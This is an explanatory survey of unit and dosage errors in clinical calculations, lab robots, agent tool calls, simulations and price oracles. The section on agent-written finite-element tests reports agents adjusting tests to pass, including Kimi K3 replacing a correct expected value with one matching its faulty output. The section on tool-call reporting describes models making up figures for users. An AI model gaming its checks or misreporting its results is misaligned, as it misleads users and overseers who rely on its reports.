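$$0.1 \times 8 \times 60 = 48\ \mu\text{g per hour}$$

and the nurse also had to dilute the drug and convert this amount to a pump rate. At 20 micrograms per mL, for example, the pump would have to deliver 2.4 mL per hour.

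| Result | Conventional methods | PEDIDOSIS app |
|---|---|---|
| Dose wrong by any amount | 51.5% | 26.4% |
| Dose more than 10% wrong | 36.2% | 15.5% |
| Dose at least 25% wrong | 18.5% | 5.7% |
| Drug prepared incorrectly | 45.7% | 21.2% |
| Adrenaline dose wrong by any amount | 36.5% | 13.2% |
| First noradrenaline dose wrong by any amount | 76.9% | 45.3% |

The app did all the calculations, but about one dose in six was off by more than 10%. Nurses still had to enter the weight, read the screen, draw up the liquid and set the pump, so most of the remaining errors presumably came from those steps.

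The result should be treated with some caution because the team that developed the app also ran the trial, and the people who scored the videos could see which method each nurse was using. But recent experience doesn't explain the app's advantage, since 62% of the nurses in the app group had given no drugs in a child's resuscitation during the previous year, compared with 39% of the others.

### Tests of models on medical calculations

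Nurses do much better on a written quiz. For *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (2025), Levin, Orkaby and colleagues gave nine dosing questions to 101 nurses who worked with children and to three language models in the summer of 2024. One question asked how much of the painkiller dipyrone to give a 10 kg child at 10 mg per kilogram. The bottle held 50 mL, with 1.25 g in every 5 mL. The child needs 100 mg and the medicine contains 250 mg per mL, so the answer is 0.4 mL, whatever the size of the bottle.

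The nurses scored 93% on average. GPT-4o and Claude got all nine questions right (the paper gives the Claude version as 3.0 in some places and 3.5 in others), and Meta's Llama 3 8B got six. Questions that are easy for nurses are not necessarily easy for a small model. Llama missed three that 91% to 98% of the nurses got right, but it correctly answered the two that the nurses found hardest.

Nine questions are too few to show that a model is reliable. A model that answers 90% of such questions correctly would get all nine right about 39% of the time. The models are also more than two years old, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

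The quiz also left out much of what makes dosing difficult. It gave every number in a sentence or two, and the nurses answered in an online survey. In the Spanish simulation, nurses handled real ampoules, syringes and pumps during an emergency. The two studies scored errors differently and tested different people, but the contrast suggests that good scores on written questions, including a model's perfect score, are weak evidence that patients would receive the right doses.

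#### Checking each step

Wang and colleagues set a harder test using MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark that covers 55 calculators doctors commonly use. The model has to find the numbers it needs in a patient's notes. The original marking scheme accepted any final answer within 5% of the correct one. They instead checked the formula, the values from the notes, the arithmetic and the final answer, and counted a response as correct only if all four were right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

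One of their cases shows how a wrong calculation could pass the original test. A patient had very high blood sugar, which lowers the measured level of sodium in the blood, and the model had to correct for this. The right formula gives

$$127 + 0.024 \times (527 - 100) = 137.2$$

The model instead calculated

$$127 + 0.016 \times 527 = 135.4$$

It had used the wrong coefficient and failed to subtract 100, but the two mistakes partly cancelled, so the answer was only 1.3% too low.

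The researchers sorted errors into eight types. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it reasoned in prose, when it also received the relevant formula from a library, and when it received the formula and wrote code for the calculation:

| Type of error | Prose only | Share of errors | With formula | With formula and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | 757 | 30.8% | 211 | 170 |
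| Arithmetic | 426 | 17.3% | 318 | 74 |
| Missing input | 308 | 12.5% | 142 | 131 |
| Misjudged clinical finding | 305 | 12.4% | 238 | 223 |
| Wrong value taken from the notes | 301 | 12.2% | 213 | 237 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 8.3% | 107 | 83 |
| Missing adjustment for sex, age or similar | 148 | 6.0% | 44 | 43 |
| Rounding | 11 | 0.4% | 35 | 22 |

Unit conversion caused about one error in twelve. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a unit the model misread in the notes could count as a wrong value instead. One answer could contain several errors.

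Giving the model the formula cut its unit conversion errors by almost half, whereas code alone had cut them by 11%. These counts suggest that the formula helped more than code, which the paper partly credits for the reduction. This is probably because a formula from a reference work comes with the units it requires, so the model doesn't have to remember whether to enter creatinine in milligrams per decilitre or micromoles per litre.

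A low count of unit errors can also be misleading. When Llama had to criticise and revise its own answers, its unit conversion errors fell from 204 to 46, the lowest of any method, but its missing inputs rose from 308 to 716. It answered only 6.8% of the formula-based questions correctly, compared with 8.3% without the revisions. A model that leaves a blood test out of its calculation can't convert that test's units wrongly, so missing inputs may have replaced unit errors.

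The benchmark itself contained a unit error. Its questions about the QT interval, a measurement of the heart's electrical activity, required answers in seconds, but the answer key was in milliseconds, so correct answers appeared to be 1,000 times too small. Wang and colleagues removed 108 of the original 1,048 questions, including these and others with faulty answers.

#### Converting between opioids

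Some conversions in medicine have no exact factor. When a patient changes from one opioid painkiller to another, a doctor has to estimate the equivalent dose of the new one, and conversion tables give only approximate values. If a table counts 1 mg of oxycodone as 1.5 mg of morphine, 60 mg of morphine a day becomes 40 mg of oxycodone. Someone who multiplies by 1.5 instead of dividing gets 90 mg, which is 2.25 times the intended dose. A unit check can't detect the mistake because both doses are in milligrams.

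In *Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion*, Marton, Corpman and colleagues (2026) tested 13 commercial models on opioid dose conversions. They counted an answer as accurate if it was between 0.85 and 1.15 times the expected dose, and also used a broader range of 0.6 to 1.7 times. Without help, the models generally did poorly by the tighter standard. The study is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

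For a given pair of drugs, each model tended to use a similar wrong ratio, whatever the dose. Asking the model again would therefore probably produce much the same mistake, as it did with the estimates that Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged. Changing the wording had a much larger effect. The researchers described each fictional patient in four ways, and the wording accounted for 76% of the variation in the answers about the same patient. A user who wants to test an answer may thus learn more by rephrasing the question than by repeating it.

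Reference tables and explanations of the units improved the results significantly. With them, more than half of the models met the tighter standard on a high proportion of conversions to morphine equivalents. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that a model made fewer conversion errors when it didn't have to recall the formula.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which answer is right. *Barriers to Safe Opioid Prescribing in Al-Ahsa Hospitals* reports that departments, and sometimes individual doctors, used different conversion tables. One pharmacist asked three doctors to convert the same opioid patch to oral morphine and got three different answers. *Beyond the Ladder*, a set of practical tools for treating acute pain, describes such tables as approximate and notes that doctors commonly cut the calculated dose by 25% to 50%, because a patient who tolerates one opioid may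 tolerate another less well.

If the preprint's expected doses came straight from the table, a model that made the usual reduction could look less accurate than one that ignored it. In the oxycodone example, a cautious doctor would start with 20 to 30 mg instead of 40. All of those doses would fail the tighter standard, and any below 24 mg would fail the broader one too.

Research on other drugs also supports caution. Suppan (2025) tested chatbots on doses of local anaesthetic and advised clinicians to rely on their own expertise until better systems exist. *Don't stop the heart*, a preprint about potassium replacement, criticises an earlier test of medical agents for using a single dosing rule, which is far simpler than the decisions doctors face.

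### When the numbers are right but the liquid is wrong

An agent can calculate a dilution correctly and still produce the wrong concentration. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controlled a pipetting robot in a laboratory at Google. The agent's task was to measure how strongly four food dyes absorbed light at different concentrations. It planned a serial dilution with 11 steps. In each step, the robot would move liquid from one well of a plastic plate to the next and mix it with water, which was meant to halve the concentration.

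The numbers in the protocol were right, but measurements showed that each step diluted the red, green and yellow dyes by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5, and the blue dye by 1.6 to 1.8. The agent noticed the shortfall and suspected poor mixing. A human operator then found the cause in a side-view video of the plate. The robot was dispensing, mixing and drawing up liquid at the very bottom of each well, where the dense dye settled, so it carried 68% to 70% of the dye to the next well instead of 50%. Some of the tips also pressed against the bottom and became partly blocked, so rows that should have been identical gave different results.

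A shortfall of this size may look minor in a single step, but each step starts from the previous one's mistake. If every step dilutes by a factor of $f$ instead of 2, then after $n$ steps

$$\text{error factor} = \left(\frac{2}{f}\right)^n$$

The table applies this formula to the factors that Delley and colleagues measured, assuming that the shortfall is the same at every step:

| Actual dilution per step | Error factor after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
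|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.43 | 6.0 | 35 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 4.2 | 18 |
| 1.6 | 1.25 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 1.8 | 1.11 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 1.92 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.99 | 1.005 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

Ten twofold dilutions should dilute a solution 1,024-fold, but if each step dilutes it only 1.5-fold, the total is 58-fold. Suppose a researcher uses such a series to find the weakest concentration at which a drug still works, and finds that it is the tenth dilution. If that dilution should contain 1 micromole per litre but contains 18, the drug will appear 18 times more potent than it is.

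The last two rows of the table show the range after the agent changed the protocol. It kept the tips 1.5 mm above the bottom and mixed each well by drawing liquid from near the bottom and releasing it near the surface. The dilution factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99. Even at 1.92, the tenth step would still be about 50% too concentrated, so a researcher who needs an accurate ten-step series has to measure it.

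The system simulates every protocol before the robot runs it, but the simulation mainly tracks volumes and positions, and the planned volumes here were correct. A unit check would have passed the protocol for the same reason.

#### Seven tips against one

In a second experiment, the robot used seven of its eight pipette tips to mix a trough of dye because there wasn't room for all eight. When it then transferred dye with all eight, the liquid from the eighth tip contained 28% to 47% less dye than the liquid from the others. The eighth tip appeared to be faulty.

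The agent tested this by leaving the first tip dry instead of the eighth. The apparent shortfall moved to the first tip, which showed that the dry tip had delivered the right amount. Mixing had coated the inside of the other seven tips with concentrated dye, which later washed into the wells and added 4.9 µL to an intended 12 µL, an excess of about 41%. Treating the seven tips that agreed as correct would have kept the error, and repeating the transfer would have reproduced it.

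The extra dye also distorted the dilution, because a fixed excess changes a small transfer proportionally more than a large one. With 4.9 µL added to each, transfers of 12 and 24 µL become 16.9 and 28.9 µL, so the second contains only 1.7 times as much dye as the first instead of twice as much. The agent found the cause itself, and the human operator only decided which of the protocol's limitations were worth fixing.

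### Assuming instead of asking

An agent can also go wrong before any liquid moves, by filling in something the scientist left out. This was the main source of error for the protocol-writing agent that *From Prompts to Protocols* tested in simulated laboratories with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent's first protocol was correct in 97% of 65 attempts at colour-mixing tasks.

However, that figure is weak evidence of how well the agent handles quantities. A typical request was to mix cyan and magenta to make purple, with no volumes specified. The test mainly measured whether the agent could choose the right tasks and put them in order. In one of its two failures, the agent mixed colours without first fetching a beaker.

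In another test, the agent had to weigh a vial. The paper counts all ten attempts as correct, although the agent assumed that the balance did not need zeroing. That assumption can change a concentration. If an empty balance reads 20 mg and the agent weighs out what appears to be 100 mg of a drug, the agent has only 80 mg. Dissolved in 100 mL, this makes a solution of 0.8 mg/mL instead of 1 mg/mL. With 10 g of the drug, the same fault would cause an error of only 0.2%.

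In a more complex test, the scientists asked the agent to optimise the crystallisation of a drug but didn't specify what to optimise. The agent chose to produce as many crystals as possible, whereas the laboratory's own program also aimed for purity and the removal of impurities. The paper attributes the difference to the open-ended request. When the agent had a tool for asking questions, it asked about the missing goals before writing the protocol.

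The paper doesn't measure how many errors the questions prevented. The agent decides when to ask, so it has to notice that an instruction is ambiguous, which is hard when one reading seems obvious. "Dilute 1:2" can mean one part stock in a total of two parts, which halves the concentration, or one part stock plus two parts water, which reduces it to a third. After ten successive dilutions, an agent that picked the wrong meaning would be off by a factor of about 58.

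## How does a wrong unit pass unnoticed through tool calls and programs?

An agent that misreads "dilute 1:2" still writes a valid protocol, and the robot still runs it. The mistake reaches the robot only if no step between the instruction and the machine catches it.

Suppose a scientist tells an agent to lower a robot's needle by 5 mm. The program that drives the robot takes distances in centimetres, so the agent has to send 0.5. This is the path the quantity takes:

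| Step | Form of the quantity | How it can go wrong | What might stop the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "5 mm" | The scientist leaves out the unit | The agent asks |
| Reading | 5 mm | The model misreads the unit or invents a missing value | Nothing automatic |
| Conversion | 0.5 cm | The model skips the conversion or inverts it | Someone reads the reasoning |
| Tool call | 0.5 | The unit disappears | Nothing automatic |
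| Schema check | 0.5 | The check passes any number | A range, if the schema has one |
| Delivery | 0.5 | Software between the model and the tool alters the call | An error, if the tool can't read the result |
| Machine | A movement | The program applies its own unit | A travel limit |
| Report | "Lowered the needle by 5 mm" | The agent repeats the instruction | Someone measures the needle |

A person reading the agent's reasoning could see that "5 mm = 5 cm" is wrong. The tool call that follows contains only a 5 or a 0.5, and either could be correct, depending on a unit that may appear only in the manual.

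A wrong number can also enter earlier, when the agent reads the request. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a study in which users left out values that a tool required. The models tended to make up plausible values instead of asking. Some models also fill in values that the task doesn't need. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models a search tool with twenty parameters for a task that needed three. In every call, two models supplied a value they could not have known, while five others never did. If the needle tool had an optional speed setting, a model that does this might choose a speed too.

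### When the unit changes in the middle of the reasoning

An agent usually converts units in its chain of thought, where a later step can reuse a number without its unit. *Fragile Thoughts* tested this with 13 models and 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers. Each model had to finish a worked solution from its first few lines. The paper compared the model's accuracy when those lines were unaltered with its accuracy when the unit in them had been changed.

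In one problem, a girl has 3 hours for her homework. The clean solution first converts this to 180 minutes, and the altered one to 10,800 seconds. The paper calls this a unit conversion error, but 10,800 seconds is the same length of time. The other altered solutions printed in the paper also change only the unit and keep the quantity right. The experiment therefore tests whether a model keeps track of units, which is easier than spotting a false conversion.

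The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. The last column gives the change in accuracy when the researchers instead planted a false sum, such as 9 × 4 = 15:

| Model | Clean start | Changed unit | Change in points | Change with a false sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 83 | 50 | −33 | −58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97 | 77 | −20 | −25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85 | 74 | −11 | −56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 91 | −8 | −7 |
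| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 | 80 | −7 | −35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 100 | 93 | −7 | −3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 | 90 | −6 | −6 |
| Ministral 8B | 95 | 89 | −6 | −29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97 | 92 | −5 | −5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 95 | −3 | −4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99 | 96 | −3 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 98 | −2 | +1 |
| Mistral Large | 97 | 96 | −1 | −8 |

The average drop was about 9 points for a changed unit and 18 for a false sum. There were only 100 problems of each type, so most of the small differences may be noise. The paper marks only the unit results for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o mini as statistically significant.

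Larger models handled false sums much better than smaller models did, but changed units only somewhat better. The paper interprets this as evidence that units remain difficult at every scale. That interpretation needs some caution, because changed units hurt most of the small models far less than false sums did, which left less room for improvement. The paper also relies on guesses for the sizes of the closed models.

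Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed the changed unit in the homework problem. It wrote that the girl had 180 minutes, "not 10800 seconds as incorrectly stated", and went on to the right answer. The two amounts are equal, so the seconds weren't incorrect, but the model had returned to the unit the problem used. GPT-4o mini first worked out 160 minutes, which was correct because the question asked for minutes, and then converted it to 9,600 seconds to match the planted line. The paper prints only these two replies to changed units and gives no count of how often each model remarked on the unit. A high score in the table may mean that a model noticed the change, or only that it restarted the calculation.

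Some answers marked wrong gave the right amount in a different unit, and a person who reads "9,600 seconds" can convert it to minutes. But if an agent enters 9,600 in a field for minutes, it sets the timer for 160 hours, nearly a week.

### A schema that accepts any number

The needle tool might describe its input like this:

```json
{
  "name": "lower_needle",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
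    "properties": {
      "distance": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["distance"]
  }
}
```

A validator, the program that compares a call with the schema, will accept a distance of 5, 0.5 or −40,000. It will reject "5 mm", the only one of these values that includes its unit, because it is text, not a number.

If the agent sends 5, the distance the needle moves depends entirely on the unit in the robot's program. Suppose the needle can travel at most 800 mm and the program refuses to go further:

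| Unit in the program | Correct number for 5 mm | Movement if the agent sends 5 | Error factor | Does the limit stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micrometres | 5,000 | 0.005 mm | 0.001 | No |
| Millimetres | 5 | 5 mm | 1 | No error |
| Centimetres | 0.5 | 50 mm | 10 | No |
| Inches | 0.197 | 127 mm | 25.4 | No |
| Metres | 0.005 | 5,000 mm | 1,000 | Yes |

The limit catches only a movement that is a thousand times too large. If the movement is a thousand times too small, the needle barely moves and the program reports it as completed.

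JSON Schema, the usual language for describing a tool's parameters, has keywords for a minimum and a maximum but no standard keyword for a unit. A tool's designer can put the unit in the parameter's name or written description. The model can read both, but a schema validator can't check that the number is in that unit.

Many designers provide even less than this. Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public descriptions of online services. Only 15.2% of the parameters had a rule beyond the basic type that a validator could enforce, such as a list of accepted values or a required format, and 1.1% had numeric limits. 29.4% had no written description. The audit included many parameters that aren't quantities and didn't count units, so it can't show how many numeric parameters leave the unit out, but it suggests that the bare schema above is fairly typical.

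A format that nearly always passes its syntax check can also hide errors. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) had small models turn customers' orders into several structured formats. Outputs in JSON and a format called EXR almost always had valid syntax, so nearly all their errors were silent, meaning the syntax check did not catch them. Outputs in another format, WORDS, broke the syntax more often, which exposed those failures. One small Qwen model produced silent errors on 10.3% of orders with EXR and 4.5% with WORDS. Valid syntax is therefore weak evidence of correct content, though these errors concerned things like negation and the number of items, not units.

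### The model's usual unit and the tool's

The conversion can also fail because the model does not detect that one is needed. *Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units*, a software practitioner's essay on tianpan.co, argues that this is the normal case. A model chooses the unit most common in its training text for that kind of value, or the one the conversation suggests. The tool's unit is whatever its builder chose, and if that is a less common unit, the model's default guess is wrong.

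The essay's main example is an agent that has to refund a customer $42. Many payment systems store amounts in cents, so the correct value is 4200. If the system stores dollars, the same value refunds $4,200. Payment systems that use cents take Japanese amounts in whole yen, so an agent that has learned to multiply every amount by 100 will overcharge a Japanese customer a hundredfold. Similarly, a timeout of 30 could be in seconds or milliseconds. According to the essay, a model will probably send pounds after a conversation about American shipping and kilograms after reading a European invoice.

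A written note about units doesn't necessarily prevent the error, according to the essay, because the model may have read "amounts are in cents" thousands of tokens before it makes the call. Numeric limits don't help much, because $500 and 500 cents are both ordinary refunds. Standard tests of agents check whether the agent picked the right tool, the call matched the schema and the task finished, and a refund in the wrong unit passes all three. If another language model grades the transcript, it may share the first model's assumption about the unit.

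This account is plausible, but the essay offers no measurements. Bui and colleagues provide evidence for part of it, finding that models default to particular units for particular subjects. They didn't test the claim that matters most for agents, which is that this default overrides a unit stated in a tool's description.

The closest controlled test is in *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models. It gives a model a user's request and a description of a tool that needs the value in another form, such as kilograms when the user gave pounds. A program then checks the converted value. The tasks also include other conversions, such as finding the postcode for a place, so the overall score is not a rate of unit errors. To measure the effect of the unit mismatch itself, researchers would have to keep the request the same and change only the tool's unit, comparing common units with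 rare ones. No published study appears to have done this.

General counts of agent failures don't show how often unit errors occur, because they put them into broader classes. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (2025) found that wrong values and wrong types were the most common faults in tool calls, but its printed example is a faulty page size. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has a class that combines units with arithmetic, precision, rounding and the formatting of quantities. Either study would count an error in which an agent sent dollars where cents were expected, but readers couldn't separate it from the other errors in the totals.

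### Between the call and the machine

Even a correct call can change before it reaches the tool. The harness, the software that runs an agent, passes the agent's calls to other programs, often through several stages. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) tested ten harnesses and found that all of them altered some calls. When the alteration affected backslashes, which have a special meaning in many programs, the wrong action ran without an error message 80.7% of the time.

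This result doesn't show that harnesses corrupt quantities, since the number 0.5 contains no backslashes, but it is a reason for caution when diagnosing errors. Judges who used only the agent's record of its calls and their results blamed the model for 95.1% of the failures in a commercial product, although the path between model and program had caused more than half of them. An investigator who finds a needle in the wrong place can't assume that the robot received the number in the agent's log.

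The receiving program may also discard the unit, because many tools convert badly formed input into something they can use. JavaScript's standard function for reading a decimal number, for example, turns the text "5 mm" into 5. If the needle tool accepted text and used that function, an agent that sent "5 mm" would still move the needle 5 cm.

tianpan.co's *Postel's Law Is a Liability at the Tool Boundary* (2026) argues that lenient tools also encourage further mistakes. A careless call that succeeds stays in the agent's context, and the model may copy it in later calls. The essay gives dollars sent for cents as the classic example of a call that succeeds with the wrong result. It is again an argument without measurements, but it describes a real difference from a rejected call, which at least tells the agent that something is wrong.

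### Four calls that all succeeded

Li and colleagues measured what happens when a call breaks a convention that the schema doesn't contain. They sent four nearly identical requests to a commercial service that searches for people by job level and company size. The service wrote a range of 51 to 200 employees as "51,200", which many readers would take for fifty-one thousand two hundred.

| Job level | Company size | Records returned |
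|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | Left out | 160,884 |

All four requests returned HTTP 200, the standard code for success, and none produced an error message. The search for "vice_president" found nobody because the service recognises only "vp". The service ignored the range when it was written with a hyphen instead of a comma, so the count is the same as with no range. Most of those 160,884 people work at companies outside the requested size.

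These are errors of vocabulary and format rather than units, but a wrong unit gets through in the same way. The tool follows a convention that its schema doesn't enforce, so the call satisfies the schema, and the tool does something the caller didn't mean and reports success. A distance of 5 that should have been 0.5 would get through by the same steps as "51-200".

The researchers then tried 219 altered values on services from 27 companies and excluded those that the service interpreted correctly. Where the schema contained the rule, all 111 remaining values produced an error. Where the rule appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 failed silently. An intermediary's validator, which checked requests before passing them on, caught 110 of the 111. It applied the same check to every request, but missed the silent failures because the schema didn't contain the rules they broke.

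Twelve models then used some of these services for ordinary tasks. One parameter took a department name, and its description gave only one example, "executive", although the service accepted at least 17 other names. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a name that the service didn't recognise. When the researchers listed the accepted names in the schema, without changing the models, there were no such failures in 89 attempts.

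Conventions that everybody shares caused no such trouble. Another service required two-letter language codes without listing any, and every model supplied "en" or "fr" correctly. By analogy, models can probably use a poorly described tool correctly if it takes the customary unit for its subject, but not if it takes an unusual one. Nobody has tested this with units.

In one respect, a wrong unit is harder to detect than the ignored range. Li and colleagues could recognise an ignored filter because removing it left the results unchanged. A needle that moves 50 mm instead of 5 mm still responds to the number it receives, so the same test would miss the error. They encountered this problem with a car search whose description listed only "used or new". Asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" in 23 of 23 attempts and received 21 plausible cars of the wrong kind, a mistake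 visible only to somebody who knew what the user wanted.

The study has some limits. The services were inexpensive, only returned information and were all available through one intermediary, Monid, with which the researchers are affiliated. The audit of public descriptions, however, didn't depend on Monid. The tests with models covered only three companies.

### What the agent reports

Li and colleagues let models continue after their tool calls, then read the final answers to the user. In 94 of 192 runs, the last search returned nothing. In 41% of those 94 runs, the models told the user that no such records existed, sometimes with a caution, and in another 12% they made up a figure. One answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies", a number that had not come from the service. When the search worked properly, the models didn't claim that records were missing.

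The models tried a different value in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none of those attempts recovered the missing records. They tried synonyms such as "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", which the service did not recognise. In one run the model dropped the filter and received 42,619,384 records, which is the other kind of silent failure.

An empty result is at least a reason for suspicion, but the needle tool would return something like "movement complete", with no distance or with the same 5 it received. The agent would then probably report that it had lowered the needle by 5 mm, because that is the figure in the instruction. A user who compared the report with the request would find that they match, although neither contains a measurement of how far the needle moved.

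### Simulations that run but solve the wrong problem

An agent that writes a program can make the same kinds of mistake inside it. Simulation files usually contain numbers without units, and the software runs whatever equations those numbers and settings define. That is why the carbon simulation ran with a molar mass of 12 kilograms per mole.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how often a simulation runs but doesn't represent what the user described. They used MOOSE, an open-source program for simulating physical processes such as heat flow and mechanical stress. Users build a MOOSE simulation from blocks, each of which adds a known term to the equations. For 220 problems, the researchers could therefore reconstruct the equations from a model's input file and compare them with those from an expert's reference file.

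In one set of tests, the three main models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, could correct their files using error messages from MOOSE. Depending on the model, 74% to 83% of the files then ran, but 39% to 40% of all 220 cases ran with the wrong physics, so about half of the simulations that ran were wrong. Error messages can't help correct these files because the files produce none. When the models instead received a list of differences between the equations in the file and those they had extracted from the request, the share of all cases that ran with the wrong physics fell to between 28% and 31%.

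"Ran" includes simulations that began solving before their first error or showed no error in the first two seconds, so some of these files might have failed later. "Wrong" means a score below 0.85 on a scale where 1 is a complete match.

These figures also don't measure how often unit errors occur. The score mainly reflects the structure of the problem, meaning the terms in the equations, the boundary and initial conditions, and the treatment of time. It gives less weight to individual values and doesn't track numbers through complicated chains of material settings. A file with every term right but a thermal conductivity a thousand times too high could still score well, so some of the simulations that the study counted as correct could contain unit errors of this kind.

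### Tests that contain the same mistake

Agents that write programs often write tests for them too. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied how well such tests work in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how an object bends, stretches or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on 17 programming tasks and could run, test and revise their code before submitting it.

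The agents submitted 926 programs that the researchers could evaluate, and 249 of them, or 27%, gave wrong results. The researchers examined how the agents had checked these 249. One program could have several weaknesses:

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Programs | Share of the 249 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant cases | 182 | 73.1% |
| Tests checked only general properties | 175 | 70.3% |
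| Tests shared an error or unverified assumption with the program | 71 | 28.5% |
| Agent adjusted the test or explained away its result | 30 | 12.0% |
| Agent changed the program after testing it | 15 | 6.0% |
| Tests allowed too large an error | 11 | 4.4% |

Shared errors were present in about 8% of all the evaluated programs. In one case, Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 used the same wrong interpretation of a material parameter in both the program and the expected results for its tests. The program passed all of those tests but failed four of the five independent checks. An agent that mistook a stiffness in megapascals for one in pascals could likewise repeat the error in both the program and its tests.

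None of the six classes is specifically about units, and the paper doesn't report how many of the programs contained a unit error. But the two most common weaknesses would both let scale errors go unnoticed. GPT-5.6 Sol tested one program only on a cube with sides of length 1, and the program later failed on a distorted shape. A cube with sides of 1 also has faces of area 1 and a volume of 1, so a test on it may not reveal that a program multiplied by a length instead of an area. With sides of 10, the same mistake would change the result tenfold.

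Checking general properties doesn't catch errors of scale either. GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, accepted a program partly because its stiffness matrix, the table of numbers that relates forces to movements, was symmetric. The matrix must be symmetric, but it would remain so even if every number in it were a thousand times too large.

An agent can also misjudge the size of a tolerance. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a test that allowed an error larger than the movement it was supposed to check. If a beam should bend by 0.2 mm and the test accepts anything within 1 mm of that, a program that predicts no bending, or a thousandth of the right amount, will pass.

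Other language models labelled the cases behind these counts. Three models labelled each of the 249 cases and agreed completely on only 104. A fourth decided the rest, so the shares in the table are approximate.

Sometimes the agent's own test found the error. On a task about a metal that hardens as it deforms, Kimi K3 had written down the correct stress, but its program gave a different value. The agent replaced the correct value with a calculation that matched the program's output and submitted the program unchanged.

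## What decides how much harm a wrong factor does?

Once a wrong number has passed every check, the damage depends on what the number controls, and the size of the error factor predicts that damage poorly. Three pricing errors on cryptocurrency lending platforms show this. On these platforms, a borrower deposits tokens as security for a loan, and a program called an oracle supplies the tokens' price. If the price falls too far, other users can pay off part of the loan and take the tokens in exchange, which is called liquidation. Any debt that remains once the tokens are gone is bad debt.

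Miller (2026), in *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*, describes the smallest of the three errors. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* and Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* cover the other two:

| Platform | Price from the oracle | Error factor | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aave, early 2026 | 2.85% too low | 0.97 | About $26 million of liquidations |
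| Moonwell, February 2026 | $1.12 instead of about $2,200 | 0.0005 | $1.78 million of bad debt |
| Moonwell, November 2025 | 1.65 million ether for a token worth roughly one | Over a million | Almost $3.7 million of bad debt |

The first result is a value of liquidations, not losses, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Still, an error of less than 3% forced the sale of millions of dollars' worth of tokens, and one of the two enormous errors caused only about twice as much bad debt as the other.

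### Patterns of harm

In the simplest case, harm is proportional to the excess. Suppose an agent has to buy 5 litres of a solvent that costs $40 a litre and that the laboratory can't return. If it orders 50 litres, the laboratory wastes $1,800. If it orders half a litre, the laboratory is 4.5 litres short and can order again. Both orders are wrong by a factor of ten, but the excess is ten times as large as the shortfall. With some medicines, however, too little can be as dangerous as too much.

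Small errors matter more when they add up over repeated steps. Suppose a vessel loses 9 mL of water an hour to evaporation, and an agent that should replace the loss adds 10 mL an hour. After 100 hours the vessel holds 100 mL too much and may overflow. If each addition were instead 1 mL too large or too small at random, most of the errors would cancel, and the total would typically be off by about 10 mL. A wrong conversion factor shifts every value in the same direction, so its errors don't cancel. This is how small errors in the thruster data put the Mars orbiter so far off course. In a serial dilution the error grows faster, because each step multiplies it.

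#### A pallet near the limit

Near a threshold, a tiny difference in the conversion factor can change the outcome. Goldsmith (2026), in *Let's Call It ~0-SUM Engineering*, a newsletter for software engineers, asked a language model whether a 454 kg pallet belonged in a freight company's tier for loads under 1,000 lb or in the heavier tier, which carries a surcharge. The model used the factor 2.20462, got 1,000.9 lb and correctly chose the heavier tier. Goldsmith warns that with the common approximation of 2.2, the result would have been 998.8 lb, which would have put the pallet in the lighter tier.

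The approximation has an error factor of 0.998, and it changes the tier only for pallets between two weights:

$$\frac{1000}{2.20462} = 453.6\ \text{kg} \qquad\qquad \frac{1000}{2.2} = 454.5\ \text{kg}$$

If a warehouse's pallets were spread evenly between 400 and 500 kg, about 1% would fall in this range. The approximation would put the other 99% in the right tier, so a test on a few ordinary pallets would probably miss the problem.

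In another of Goldsmith's tests, a model added up a 25-line invoice and got $9,094.31 instead of $9,194.33. That error is 1.1%, about five times the pallet's, but it costs about $100 at most unless the total is also used to decide something else, such as who has to approve the payment.

The Aave error also caused harm through a threshold. A price 2.85% too low doesn't matter to a borrower whose tokens are worth twice the loan, but it made borrowers who were already close to the limit appear to have crossed it. The platform's rules then allowed others to liquidate them automatically.

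#### One setting, many victims

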